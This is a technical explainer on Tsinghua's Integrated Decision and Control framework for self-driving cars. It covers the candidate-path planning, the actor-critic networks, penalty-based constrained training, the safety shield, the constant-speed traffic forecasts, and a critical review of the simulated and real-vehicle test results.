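# Integrated Decision and Control: Shengbo Eben Li's framework for autonomous driving

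## What is Integrated Decision and Control, and how does it divide the task of driving?

Integrated Decision and Control (IDC) is a framework for the part of a self-driving car's software that turns knowledge of the surroundings into steering and acceleration. It has two layers. The upper layer, static path planning, draws several possible paths from the road layout and traffic rules, ignoring everything that moves. The lower layer, dynamic optimal tracking, picks one of those paths ten times a second and follows it while avoiding other road users. Two neural networks, trained in simulation, carry out most of the lower layer's tasks on the road.

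IDC comes from the Intelligent Driving Laboratory (iDLab), Shengbo Eben Li's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li earned his doctorate in vehicle engineering at Tsinghua in 2009 and became a full professor there in 2020, according to Tsinghua University's page *Shengbo Eben LI*. His early papers deal with cruise control, fuel saving and convoys of connected cars. His textbook, Li (2023), *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision and Optimal Control*, explains the connection between reinforcement learning and optimal control, which IDC also combines. The framework first appeared in Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021), *Integrated Decision and Control*, whose lead author, Yang Guan, was then a doctoral student in the lab. Its eight authors posted the paper as a preprint on 18 March 2021, revised it that May and published the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in 2023.

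### From perception to steering

A self-driving car first uses cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) to list nearby road users with their positions, speeds and headings, and a positioning system to place itself on a map. "Decision and control" covers everything after that, up to setting the angle of the front wheels and the acceleration. For example, in a later experiment reported in *Integrated Decision and Control for High-Level Automated Vehicles by Mixed Policy Gradient*, Guan, Tang and colleagues (2022) installed IDC in a car that already ran the driving system of DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. They replaced the prediction, planning and control modules, and kept DiDi's perception, localisation and maps.

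Those modules are typical of the decomposed scheme, the 2021 paper's term for a driving system built as a chain. A prediction module forecasts where each nearby road user will go. A behaviour module then picks a manoeuvre, usually by following hand-written rules, and a trajectory planner computes a collision-free curve in space and time. Finally, a controller steers the car along the curve.

End-to-end driving replaces the chain with neural networks. In the 2021 paper, the term refers to networks that take perception results as input and produce driving commands. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles*, a companion paper from the same group, use it for networks that start from raw camera or lidar data, which is closer to the usual sense today. Many such networks learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial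 and error. A policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action, controls a car in a simulator. The results are scored, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total score. The designer decides what counts towards the score, such as progress, comfort or the absence of collisions.

IDC also uses reinforcement learning, but it divides driving differently from either scheme. The decomposed scheme divides it by function into forecasting, deciding, planning and steering. IDC divides it by whether the relevant facts are fixed or changing. The upper layer handles lanes, stop lines and speed limits, while the lower layer handles cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The framework is called "integrated" because the lower layer makes the decision and computes the control in a single step.

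### Drawing the candidate paths

The upper layer draws its paths as cubic Bézier curves, a standard way of making a smooth line from four points. The curve starts at the first point and ends at the fourth, and the middle two determine how it bends. For a left turn, the first point might lie in the lane where the car waits and the fourth in one of the lanes it could turn into. Guan and colleagues simulated a junction with three exit lanes, which gave three candidate paths.

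The software can compute these curves in advance and store them in the electronic map, so that it only has to look them up on the road. Or it can compute new curves while driving, always starting from the car's current position, which takes somewhat longer but allows more complex manoeuvres.

Simple rules also give each path an expected speed. The 2021 simulations used one fixed value. *Integrated Decision and Control at Multi-Lane Intersections with Mixed Traffic Flow* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) set out fuller rules with two speed profiles. On green, the car gets the "pass" profile, which is slightly slower inside the junction than outside it. On red, it gets the "stop" profile, which falls gradually to zero. On yellow, it gets the pass profile if it could not stop comfortably before the line and the junction is not crowded. Otherwise, it gets the stop profile.

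A candidate path therefore specifies a line on the road and a target speed, but no times. This is the main reason the upper layer needs little computation. A planner that commits the car to being at a certain spot at a certain moment has to forecast where everybody else will be at that moment, and IDC's upper layer doesn't. However, the car can't simply follow the path as drawn, because a lorry may be blocking it. Guan and colleagues treat the paths only as references and note that the line the car actually drives can differ from them considerably.

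### Choosing a path and following it

To see what the lower layer does, it helps to begin with the version that needs no neural networks. For each candidate path, Guan and colleagues write down a constrained optimal control problem (OCP): find the controls over a short future period that make a cost as small as possible while obeying stated limits. The cost is

$$J=\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left[(x_i^{\mathrm{ref}}-x_i)^{\top}Q\,(x_i^{\mathrm{ref}}-x_i)+u_i^{\top}R\,u_i\right]$$

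The car's predicted state $x_i$ at step $i$ consists of its position, forward and sideways speed, heading and rate of turn. The reference $x_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the nearest point on the candidate path, together with the expected speed. The controls $u_i$ are the front-wheel angle and the acceleration, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how much each kind of error or effort counts. The sum covers the next 2.5 seconds, in 25 steps of a tenth of a second. With the weights from the 2021 simulations, being one metre off the path adds 0.04 to the sum at each step, the same as being 2 metres per second off the expected speed.

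The limits concern safety. The car must keep a set distance from each relevant road user and from the road edge, and stay behind the stop line when the light is red. Checking the distance to other road users requires a forecast of their movement, so IDC still uses prediction. The OCP includes a very simple model in which every other vehicle holds its present speed and turns at a preset rate.

Solving such a problem afresh at every time step, carrying out only the first control and then starting over is called model predictive control (MPC). An MPC version of IDC would solve one OCP per candidate path, compare the lowest achievable costs and follow the cheapest path. IDC keeps this logic and puts two networks where the solver would be. The critic estimates the cost of following a given path. The actor is the policy, and it outputs the controls. One pass through the loop goes as follows:

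1. The software builds one state, a list of numbers, for each candidate path. For the left turn in the 2021 simulations the list had 41 entries: six for the car's own motion, four for each of eight vehicles that might get in its way, and three for the car's errors in position, heading and speed relative to the path. Only those last three differ between candidates.
2. The critic turns each list into a single number, the predicted cost.
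3. The software selects the path with the lowest predicted cost.
4. The actor takes the list for that path and outputs a front-wheel angle and an acceleration.
5. The safety shield, an online check, lets the action through or replaces it with the nearest one that it predicts to be safe. The car then carries it out.

A tenth of a second later the loop begins again with new measurements.

The critic is trained to predict only $J$, which has no term for coming too close to another car. Danger affects the prediction indirectly, when a path would force the actor to brake or swerve. The car then drops below its expected speed or leaves its line, which raises the predicted $J$. The ranking of paths therefore depends on how reliably the actor avoids collisions. If the actor failed to brake on a dangerous path, the critic could still predict a low $J$ for it.

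Describing a path with just three numbers also has a weakness. Candidate paths that leave from the same lane nearly overlap at the start, so their errors there hardly differ. Later versions give the networks more information. Ren and colleagues added the path's position, heading and expected speed at points 5, 10 and 15 metres ahead, and the 2022 version added a label identifying the path.

### An unprotected left turn

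Suppose a car is making an unprotected left turn, where oncoming traffic also has a green light, in a country that drives on the right. It has three candidate paths, ending in the inner, middle and outer lanes of the road it is joining. The inner path makes the tightest turn. The outer path runs further into the junction before crossing the oncoming lane, so it is the natural choice for passing behind an oncoming car. The critic scores below are invented for illustration, and lower is better.

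| Situation | Inner path | Middle path | Outer path | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car 60 m away | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | Inner |
| Oncoming car 30 m away | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.1 | Outer |
| Oncoming car 10 m away | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 | Outer |
| It has passed; another car is turning into the outer lane | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | Middle |

At 12 metres per second, the oncoming car needs five seconds to cover 60 metres. The cost covers only the next 2.5 seconds, so at first the car hardly affects the scores and the shortest turn is selected. At 30 metres, the car falls within that period. On the inner path, the actor would now have to brake hard and wait, which adds a lot to the cost. Under the 2021 weights, a car that stays 5 metres per second below its expected speed for the full 2.5 seconds accumulates a cost of 6.25 from that error alone. On the outer path, the actor can keep moving slowly and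 pass behind the oncoming car. Once that car has gone, the outer lane is about to fill up, and the middle path then has the lowest cost.

The group's test drives contain similar sequences. Guan and colleagues describe a left turn with a real car and simulated traffic, in which the car slowed down and switched to path 4 to pass behind a fast oncoming vehicle. A second oncoming vehicle was slower, so the car sped up to go first, switching from path 4 to path 3 and then to path 2, away from the approaching vehicle. The system produced both manoeuvres by comparing the paths' costs and following the lowest-cost path, without a rule for "yield" or "go first".

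The selection rule doesn't consider the previous choice, so it could in principle switch back and forth between two paths with nearly equal scores. A car already on a path has less tracking error there than on the others, which works against switching.

### Moving the work offline

The networks save time. Without them, the car's computer would have to solve an OCP for every candidate path at every time step, each of which, according to Guan and colleagues, can have hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints. A solver improves its solution step by step, and takes longer when more road users add constraints. A trained network needs only one pass of fixed length. The 2021 networks had two hidden layers of 256 units each, so scoring three paths and computing one action takes roughly 300,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can handle easily. Heavy traffic does not increase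 this number, because the state has room for a fixed number of vehicles. In the group's simulations, the networks took about 10 milliseconds and MPC about 1,000.

The optimisation happens before the car goes out, in a training process that penalises broken limits more and more heavily. The результат is less exact than MPC, which solves each situation as it arises, because the actor uses one set of weights for every situation and can only approximate each solution. Guan and colleagues show that the two would agree if the networks could fit any function perfectly, and they acknowledge that real networks cannot. Because MPC and the actor address the same problem, an engineer can run MPC on the same situation and compare its solution with the network's. This is a large part of what the group means by calling IDC interpretable.

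The same tracking problem also covers several driving tasks. Whether the car is turning left, going straight or turning right, it has to stay near a path, hold a speed and keep its distance from other road users. The candidate paths and relevant road users change with the task, but the form of the cost function doesn't, so engineers don't have to design a new one for each manoeuvre. Guan and colleagues expect the same to hold for roundabouts and ramps, where the road layout also supplies the paths.

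At first, however, this single problem still required a separate network for each task. The 2021 state listed vehicles by their route through the junction, and the relevant routes differ between left and right turns, so each task had its own list and its own training. The version by Jiang and colleagues, which added cyclists and pedestrians, had three separate policies, with states of 64 numbers for turning left, 32 for turning right and 36 for going straight. In 2022, Guan and colleagues listed this reliance on hand-made lists as one of IDC's main shortcomings. Their revised system weights each road user in view by importance, combines them all into a fixed-length summary, and adds a marker for the current task, so that one policy can handle all three tasks.

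## How does IDC learn to drive within safety constraints, and how far do they bind?

In training, IDC penalizes the actor for actions that break its safety limits. On the road, the safety shield checks each action against these limits before the car carries it out. The penalty and the shield both rely on the same simple forecast of where other vehicles will go, and neither guarantees that the car will stay within the limits.

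### The limits in full

For each candidate path, Guan and colleagues minimise the cost $J$ given earlier. With its limits, the constrained optimal control problem (OCP) is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{24}}\quad & J\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{i+1}=F_{\mathrm{ego}}(x_i,u_i)\\
& x^j_{i+1}=F_{\mathrm{pred}}(x^j_i)\\
& \mathrm{dist}(x_i,x^j_i)\ge D_{\mathrm{veh}}\\
& \mathrm{dist}(x_i,x^{\mathrm{road}}_i)\ge D_{\mathrm{road}}\\
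& x_i\ \text{behind the stop line if the light is red}
\end{aligned}$$

The function $F_{\mathrm{ego}}$ computes how the ego vehicle, the car that IDC drives, responds to steering and acceleration. It is a "bicycle" model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. $F_{\mathrm{pred}}$ moves every other vehicle $j$ forward by one step, and $x^{\mathrm{road}}_i$ is the nearest point on the road edge.

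Guan and colleagues cover each vehicle with two circles of radius 2.5 metres, one towards the front and one towards the rear, because a single circle would fit a car's long shape badly. The centres of the ego vehicle's circles must stay at least 5 metres from the centres of every other vehicle's circles, which gives four constraints per other vehicle at every step. With eight other vehicles and 25 steps, one path has 8 × 4 × 25 = 800 constraints, not counting those for the road edges. For a red light, the software places two virtual cars on the stop line, so the same distance rule holds the ego vehicle back.

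The formula printed in the 2021 paper compares a squared distance with a plain one. Read literally, it would let the circle centres come as close as $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2 metres. In their follow-up, Ren and colleagues compare the plain distance with the sum of the two radii, as this report does. Lanes in the 2021 simulation were 3.75 metres wide, so two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes would break a 5-metre rule without being in danger. Ren and colleagues shrank the circles, giving cars a radius of 1.75 metres, which reduces the required distance between two cars to 3.5 metres. They gave cyclists a radius of 2.0 metres and pedestrians 2.2, so the car must leave more room for them.

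### One training problem for every situation

An MPC solver takes one situation and one path and returns a sequence of controls. Training has to find a single set of network weights, $\theta$, that produces good controls in all situations. Guan and colleagues therefore include the path in the state, next to the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic, and minimise the average cost over many states:

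$$\min_{\theta}\; J_{\mathrm{actor}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\!\left[\sum_{i=0}^{24} l\big(s_i,\pi_\theta(s_i)\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_e(s_i)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } e,i$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the actor, $l$ is the cost of one step, and $g_e$ is the margin by which a state satisfies constraint $e$, such as the distance between two circle centres minus 5 metres.

The starting states $s_0$ come from driving in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The training software picks a candidate path at random, places the ego vehicle and the traffic, and lets the current actor drive. It stores up to 500,000 of the resulting states and draws batches of 1,024 from them. From each state in a batch, it computes the next 2.5 seconds with $F_{\mathrm{ego}}$ and $F_{\mathrm{pred}}$, using the actor's outputs as the controls. Both functions are explicit formulas, so the software can differentiate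 through all 25 steps and compute how a small change in each of the actor's weights would alter the cost. The critic learns to predict the total cost of these same computed futures.

SUMO therefore supplies the starting situations, but $F_{\mathrm{pred}}$ predicts the traffic used to check whether the actor gets too close to anything over the next 2.5 seconds. It keeps every other vehicle at a constant speed, whereas a SUMO driver might brake or give way. The actor learns to avoid collisions with the predicted vehicles, so its safety around actual ones depends on how accurate the predictions are.

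### Turning limits into penalties

Ordinary gradient descent has no means of enforcing constraints. The training algorithm, which Guan and colleagues call the generalized exterior point method (GEP), replaces them with a penalty:

$$J_p(\theta,\rho)=J_{\mathrm{actor}}(\theta)+\rho\,J_{\mathrm{penalty}}(\theta),\qquad J_{\mathrm{penalty}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\!\left[\sum_{i}\sum_{e}\max\{0,-g_e(s_i)\}^2\right]$$

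The penalty is zero when every constraint holds and grows with the square of any violation. The factor $\rho$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the tracking cost. GEP runs a fixed number of gradient updates, multiplies $\rho$ by a constant, and continues from the current weights. The classical exterior point method, which approaches the permitted region from outside, instead solves each penalised problem completely before raising $\rho$.

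Squaring the violation makes the penalty large for deep violations and small for shallow ones. Suppose $\rho$ is 6.7 and two circle centres are 4 metres apart when the minimum is 5. That adds 6.7 to the cost at each step, as much as being 13 metres off the path. If they are 4.9 metres apart, the penalty is only 0.067, the same as being 1.3 metres off the path. Intruding by 10 centimetres therefore lowers the total cost whenever it reduces the tracking cost by more than 0.067.

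### The convergence theorem and the actual settings

Guan and colleagues prove that GEP converges to the right answer under certain conditions. Let $\theta_k$ and $\rho_k$ be the weights and the penalty factor at the end of round $k$, a round being the updates between two increases. Let $m_k$ be the minimum of $J_p$ over all possible weights when the penalty factor is $\rho_k$. Guan and colleagues assume that

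$$J_p(\theta_k,\rho_k)-m_k\le\Delta_k,\qquad \sum_k\Delta_k<\infty,$$

where the gaps $\Delta_k$ are never negative and never increase. If the tracking cost and the penalty are continuous functions of the weights, then the limit of any convergent subsequence of the $\theta_k$ solves the original constrained problem. An actor with those limiting weights would break no constraints.

The core of the proof is short. Let $J^*$ be the lowest tracking cost of any actor that obeys all the limits. Such an actor pays no penalty, so the minimum of $J_p$ cannot exceed $J^*$, and therefore

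$$J_{\mathrm{actor}}(\theta_k)+\rho_k\,J_{\mathrm{penalty}}(\theta_k)\le J^*+\Delta_k.$$

The right-hand side stays bounded. If $\rho_k$ grows without limit, the penalty on the left has to shrink to zero.

The assumption is demanding. It refers to the global minimum over all the weights of a neural network, roughly 77,000 in the 2021 actor. Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum instead, and nobody can measure the gap because the global minimum can't be computed. The gaps must also shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, which rules out a rate of $1/k$ but allows $1/k^2$. Guan and colleagues assume all this without showing that it holds for their networks.

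The proof also assumes that some actor satisfies every constraint in every training state. If the simulator produces a state from which a violation is unavoidable, neither that actor nor $J^*$ exists. Under a strict 5-metre rule, two cars starting side by side in neighbouring lanes would create such a state.

In the proof, the penalty factor $\rho$ grows without bound. In the reported settings, it starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.1 every 10,000 iterations, and training stops after 200,000. That allows 19 or 20 increases, depending on whether the last one counts, so $\rho$ ends at about 6 or 7.

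A toy problem shows why this matters. Minimise $(x-1)^2$ subject to $x\le 0$. The correct answer is $x=0$. With a squared penalty, the problem becomes minimising $(x-1)^2+\rho x^2$ for positive $x$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x=\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

At $\rho=1$ the solution is 0.5, at $\rho=6.7$ it is about 0.13, and at $\rho=100$ it is about 0.01. It always violates the constraint, even though the optimisation is perfect. For IDC, the inequality in the proof implies that $J_{\mathrm{penalty}}$ is at most $(J^*+\Delta_k)/\rho_k$, since the tracking cost can't be negative. With $\rho$ at 6.7, this bound is about 15% of $J^*+\Delta_k$.

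The practical effect may be modest. Guan and colleagues report that the penalty fell to approximately zero in training for all three driving tasks. The circles also include a generous margin. Two cars, each 2 metres wide, touch side by side when their centrelines are 2 metres apart, so they do not collide when their centres are 4.9 metres apart. Training produces a strong preference for keeping the distance but tolerates small shortfalls.

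Later versions changed the schedule and the penalty. Ren and colleagues list the same factor of 1.1 but an interval of only 100 iterations. Over 200,000 iterations, this would raise $\rho$ to about $10^{82}$. Single-precision arithmetic can only hold numbers up to about $10^{38}$, so either the interval is a misprint or the software stops raising $\rho$ at some point. In the 2022 system, Guan and colleagues replaced the square in the penalty with an absolute value. In the toy problem, a penalty of $\rho|x|$ for positive $x$ gives exactly $x=0$ once $\rho$ reaches 2, so $\rho$ no longer has to grow forever.

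### Why the trained policy has no strict guarantee

Guan and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that the policy has "no strict safety guarantee" and is only approximately safe, for two reasons. The constraints apply at every point of a continuous state space, so there are infinitely many of them, but training checks only a finite sample. Also, a real network can only approximate the exact OCP solutions.

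Averaging makes the sampling problem worse. Suppose one state in a thousand leads to a 1-metre violation for a single step. With $\rho$ at 6.7, that violation adds less than 0.007 to the average cost. A slight improvement in everyday tracking could outweigh it, even though somebody may get hurt in the rare state. Raising $\rho$ gives the violation more weight, but it doesn't help with dangerous situations that never appeared in the sample.

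### The safety shield

Guan and colleagues added the shield because of these gaps. It takes the actor's output $u^*$ and solves

$$u^{\mathrm{safe}}=\arg\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}_{\mathrm{safe}}(s)}\|u-u^*\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{U}_{\mathrm{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions for which the next five predicted states satisfy the distance constraints. In one simulated left turn, the shield stepped in as the car tried to get round an oncoming vehicle.

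Which action is "nearest" depends on the units, because the formula adds a squared wheel angle in radians to a squared acceleration in metres per second squared. Turning the front wheels by a further 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) therefore counts as a far smaller change than braking by an extra 1 m/s². Unless the software rescales the two controls, the shield will tend to swerve rather than brake.

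The shield's five steps cover only half a second. Ren and colleagues limit the ego vehicle's braking to 3 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 16.7 metres to stop, but it covers 5 metres in half a second. If a stationary obstacle lies ahead, the shield will first intervene when the car is about 5 metres from the edge of the obstacle's safety zone. Full braking from there would carry the car nearly 12 metres past that edge, far more than the circles' margin allows. When the car needs more than those 5 metres to stop, the actor must already have slowed it down. The actor's training covers 2.5 seconds, or 25 metres at this speed.

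The shield also can't choose an action if none would keep the next five states safe, because $\mathcal{U}_{\mathrm{safe}}(s)$ is then empty and the minimisation has no solution. Guan and colleagues don't specify what the car should do in that case, though full braking would be an obvious fallback.

Li's group later studied this problem in general terms in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial that Li co-wrote. In it, a state is initially feasible if some policy can satisfy the constraints over the period that the controller checks, and endlessly feasible if this remains true at every later step, whichever permitted actions the car takes. In the tutorial's example, one car follows another under a rule that checks only whether the two will be apart at the next time step. If the following car is going far too fast, it keeps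 passing this check until it is so close that braking cannot prevent a collision.

They also simulated a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car could brake at up to 10 m/s², and an MPC controller was set to avoid a crash with as little braking as possible. In one run, the controller planned five steps of 0.1 seconds ahead, as far as IDC's shield does. It braked too little early on, and by the fourth step a crash was unavoidable. In further runs with short look-aheads, the car crashed even from starting points where full braking would have prevented a crash. With ten steps, the controller avoided a crash from almost every starting point where that was possible. Although an MPC controller isn't a shield, the two share a weakness, because minimising braking and choosing the "nearest action" both favour the smallest correction that passes the current check.

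A better constraint can make up for a short look-ahead. In the braking example, Yang and colleagues require the distance to the obstacle to be at least $v^2/(2\times 10)$, the distance the car needs to stop from speed $v$. A car that meets this condition at every step can always stop in time, so checking the current state and the next one is enough. Traffic at a junction has no formula this simple. Neural networks can learn an approximate constraint, but Yang and colleagues note that such methods often lack formal guarantees.

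### A forecast at constant speed

The actor's training and the shield both depend on $F_{\mathrm{pred}}$, which uses constant speeds and preset turning rates. The turning rate is zero outside the junction and for vehicles going straight through it. Inside the junction, vehicles turning left follow a circle of radius 26.875 metres, and those turning right follow a circle of radius 15.625 metres. These radii match the lane centres of the simulated junction, a square with 50-metre sides, so a junction of another size would need new ones. $F_{\mathrm{pred}}$ also requires each vehicle's intended direction as an input. SUMO can supply this, but on a public road the system would have to infer it.

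The assumption of constant speed is reasonable over a short time but becomes poor over a longer one. If a car travelling at 10 m/s starts to brake at 4 m/s², the model places it 25 metres further on after 2.5 seconds. The car has actually stopped after half that distance, so the forecast is wrong by 12.5 metres, more than two car lengths. After half a second the error is only 0.5 metres. The shield's forecasts are therefore fairly accurate but cover too little time, while those used to train the actor cover enough time but are much less accurate.

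IDC takes new measurements and decides again every tenth of a second. In that time, the braking car falls only 2 centimetres behind its forecast position, and the next forecast starts from the car's actual position. This stops errors from accumulating, and it is also why MPC can work with rough models.

But each new forecast starts from the braking car's current, lower speed and again wrongly assumes that the braking has ended. The actor can't correct for this directly, because the 2021 state gives only each vehicle's position, heading and speed, not its acceleration or brake lights. Suppose the ego vehicle is following that car at the same 10 m/s. When the braking begins, the forecast gap is constant, so there is no reason to slow down. Half a second later the car in front has slowed to 8 m/s, and the new forecast shows the gap shrinking by 5 metres over the next 2.5 seconds. By then the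 ego vehicle has already travelled 5 metres at full speed. If it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs another 16.7 metres to stop, and it will avoid a collision only if the gap was more than about 9 metres to begin with.

The forecast also ignores how other road users react to the ego vehicle. If an oncoming driver would slow down to let it turn, the model still predicts that the driver won't yield, so the car may wait unnecessarily. It is more dangerous when a driver speeds up to close a gap that the model predicts will stay open. Guan and colleagues kept the same simple prediction model in their 2022 system, although its training also uses what the other road users actually did in the simulator.

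## What did the simulated and real-vehicle tests show?

In the tests that Li's group ran in 2021 and 2022, IDC computed commands fast enough for real-time driving, and the vehicles it controlled rarely hit anything. But the tests were small. The largest had 100 simulated crossings per method, and the only one with real road users had 32 prearranged scenarios.

### The simulated junction

Guan and colleagues ran their main tests in SUMO, at the same junction where they had trained the networks. Each approach had three lanes, one each for turning left, going straight and turning right. SUMO sent 800 vehicles an hour down each lane, or one every 4.5 seconds on average, and controlled them with its own models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. The ego vehicle started at random on the southern approach and had to make an unprotected left turn, go straight or turn right.

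### The comparison with MPC

To check the networks against exact solutions, Guan and colleagues gave the same constrained problems to Ipopt, an open-source solver. The solver and the networks chose the same path, and their steering and acceleration followed similar curves. This MPC version took about 1,000 milliseconds per decision, which was too slow for IDC's 100-millisecond cycle. The networks took less than 10 milliseconds.

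The group repeated the comparison in its two other 2021 papers, with similar results. Jiang and colleagues used a right turn, and Ren and colleagues used one randomly chosen left turn. Jiang and colleagues say in their abstract that the time fell by three orders of magnitude, but their figures, 10 milliseconds against about 1,000, show a drop of two orders. All three papers show the agreement as plotted curves and don't give an average error over many situations.

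The curves are good evidence that training worked in the situations plotted, but they don't show whether the resulting actions were safe. The solver and the networks use the same cost function, limits and constant-speed forecast, so an oncoming driver who unexpectedly speeds up will cause the same error in both.

The difference in computing time also depends on how well the group implemented MPC. Ipopt is a general-purpose solver, and code written for this one problem would probably run faster. It would have to be ten times faster than Ipopt to fit into IDC's cycle and a hundred times faster to match the networks. In their survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024) warn that MPC is hard to implement well and that several studies have compared learned controllers with versions of MPC that fall short of its potential. Their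 warning is about the field in general, not IDC.

### One hundred crossings

Guan and colleagues then compared IDC with two other ways of driving through the junction. The rule-based planner finds a trajectory with A*, a standard search algorithm, and follows it with a simple feedback controller. The model-free learner is a policy trained by reinforcement learning without any formulas for how the car or the traffic moves. These are the results of 100 simulations:

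| Measure | IDC | Rule-based planner | Model-free learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time, upper quantile (ms) | 5.81 | 73.99 | 4.91 |
| Average time to cross (s) | 7.86 | 24.4 | 6.73 |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Red-light violations | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Decisions that took over 1 second | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Comfort index (lower is smoother) | 1.84 | 1.41 | 3.21 |

The comfort index is 1.4 times the root mean square of the car's combined forward and sideways acceleration. So IDC's score corresponds to a typical acceleration of about 1.3 m/s², compared with 1.0 for the planner and 2.3 for the learner.

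IDC's advantage over the rule-based planner is speed. It computed commands about 13 times faster, and it crossed the junction in a third of the time because the planner tended to stop and wait for others. The planner's 13 late decisions matter because a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 10 metres in the second before a new command arrives. The table doesn't support Guan and colleagues' claim that IDC was also safer and more compliant than both alternatives. The planner had no collisions or red-light violations either, and it gave a smoother ride.

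A hundred crossings are also too few to show that a system is safe. If the true risk were 3% per crossing, a run of 100 without a collision would still happen about one time in twenty. At that risk, a car crossing 20 such junctions a day would crash about four times a week. The result is also compatible with a far lower risk.

The difference between IDC and the model-free learner is much too large to be chance, but the learner had a crude objective, with a reward of 100 for crossing safely and −100 for a collision. Guan and colleagues mention no penalty for running a red light, so the 17 violations are unsurprising. IDC had explicit distance limits, a rule for red lights and a model of the car's movement. A model-free algorithm trained with IDC's cost function and penalties would have been a more informative baseline. Without a test of IDC with the safety shield switched off, nobody can tell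 how many of the 100 crossings would have ended in a collision if the actor had driven alone.

### Adding cyclists and pedestrians

The main 2021 tests had only cars. Jiang and colleagues added bicycle lanes and crossings, with 800 vehicles, 100 bicycles and 450 pedestrians an hour per lane. They illustrate each of the three manoeuvres with a drive in which the car brakes for cyclists and pedestrians or passes behind them, but they give no collision counts. Their version used a fixed rule to pick the path with the greatest total distance from other road users, so these drives don't test the critic's choice of path.

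Ren and colleagues counted collisions at a junction with 400 vehicles, 100 bicycles and 400 pedestrians an hour per lane. The ego vehicle's simulated camera, radar and lidar had ranges of 60 to 80 metres, could not detect road users hidden behind others, and produced measurements with random errors.

The study's main purpose was to compare two ways of describing the traffic to the networks. One version of IDC used a fixed list of the nearest eight vehicles, four cyclists and four pedestrians, sorted by distance. When two pedestrians are almost equally far away, a single step can swap their places in such a list, and the network's input jumps although the scene has hardly changed. The new version passes each road user through a small encoding network and adds up the results. The order then makes no difference, and the number of road users can vary. As a baseline, SUMO's own driver model drove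 the car. Each method had 100 runs:

| Measure | IDC, summed encoding | IDC, fixed list | SUMO driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Red-light violations | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average time to cross (s) | 24.46 | 25.73 | 66.18 |
| Comfort index | 2.63 | 3.96 | 4.34 |
| Average computing time (ms) | 7.24 | 5.96 | not given |

The collision count includes runs in which the car left the road. The new encoding probably reduced collisions, because a gap as wide as 1 against 8 would appear in only 3% to 4% of such comparisons if the two IDC versions were equally safe. The difference between IDC's one collision and the driver model's two could easily be chance. IDC's clearest gain over the rule-based method is in crossing time, as in the car-only test.

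IDC had no collisions in the earlier test, but it did collide in these runs, which had half as many cars per lane and added cyclists, pedestrians and imperfect sensors. Ren and colleagues call the fixed-list version, which had eight collisions, the original IDC. However, that version sorted vehicles by distance, while the original sorted them by their route through the junction, so these runs did not retest the earlier system. Their paper also doesn't describe a safety shield. If the runs had none, the collision counts reflect the trained networks alone.

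### A real car in simulated traffic

In 2021, Guan and colleagues also installed IDC in a Changan CS55, a Chinese SUV, and drove it through a real junction in the Suzhou area. For legal reasons, they used traffic and signals simulated in SUMO instead of the junction's own. At every step, the software placed the car's measured position and speed in the simulated junction, identified the simulated vehicles around it, and sent all this information to the networks.

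This set-up tests whether a policy trained on a simplified model can control a real car, with its actual steering, brakes and delays. It doesn't test perception, because SUMO provides the position of every other vehicle, and it doesn't test how the car copes with human drivers.

The car made nine runs, three for each manoeuvre, from random starting conditions. Guan and colleagues ended each run once the car had crossed without a collision or a traffic violation, and they mention no failures. Every step took less than 15 milliseconds on a computer with an ordinary laptop processor. Nine runs are weak evidence of safety, because a car with a 28% risk of collision per crossing would still complete nine runs without a collision about one time in twenty.

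The group then added random errors to the networks' inputs, in seven levels from none to severe, and had the car make one left turn at each level. The car's movements hardly changed up to level 3, where the errors had a standard deviation of 15 centimetres in other vehicles' positions, 0.15 m/s in their speeds and 4.2 degrees in their headings. At level 6, with twice those errors, the steering fluctuated more and the car swayed, though Guan and colleagues judged that it remained stable. The errors were independent from one step to the next, so they partly cancelled out over a second or two. The test didn't include the lasting errors that real perception systems also make, such as missing a cyclist.

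In another left turn, a person grabbed the steering wheel twice. As the car entered the junction, the person turned the wheel 100 degrees to the left, and IDC immediately steered back. Six seconds later, in the middle of the turn, the person straightened the wheel from 90 degrees to zero. IDC then turned it to 240 degrees and completed the manoeuvre. The networks respond to the car's current state instead of following a stored sequence of commands, so they can continue from wherever the disturbance leaves the car.

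### Training on data as well as a model

The 2021 training method, GEP, computes every improvement from formulas for the car and the traffic. If those formulas are wrong, more driving doesn't correct them. For the 2022 system, which they built with DiDi, Guan and colleagues replaced GEP with constrained mixed policy gradient (CMPG). A gradient here is an estimate of how a small change in each of the policy's weights would alter the result. CMPG computes two such estimates and takes a weighted average:

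$$\nabla_\theta J\approx w_{\text{data}}\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{data}}+w_{\text{model}}\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{model}}$$

CMPG computes the model gradient by differentiating through a predicted future, as in GEP. For the data gradient, it uses recorded drives in the simulator to train additional networks, called Q-functions, which estimate the total future reward and constraint violation after a given action. If simulated drivers often brake where the formulas predict constant speed, the Q-functions can learn this. The model gradient speeds up early learning but carries over the model's errors. Learning from the data gradient is slower but can eventually be more accurate.

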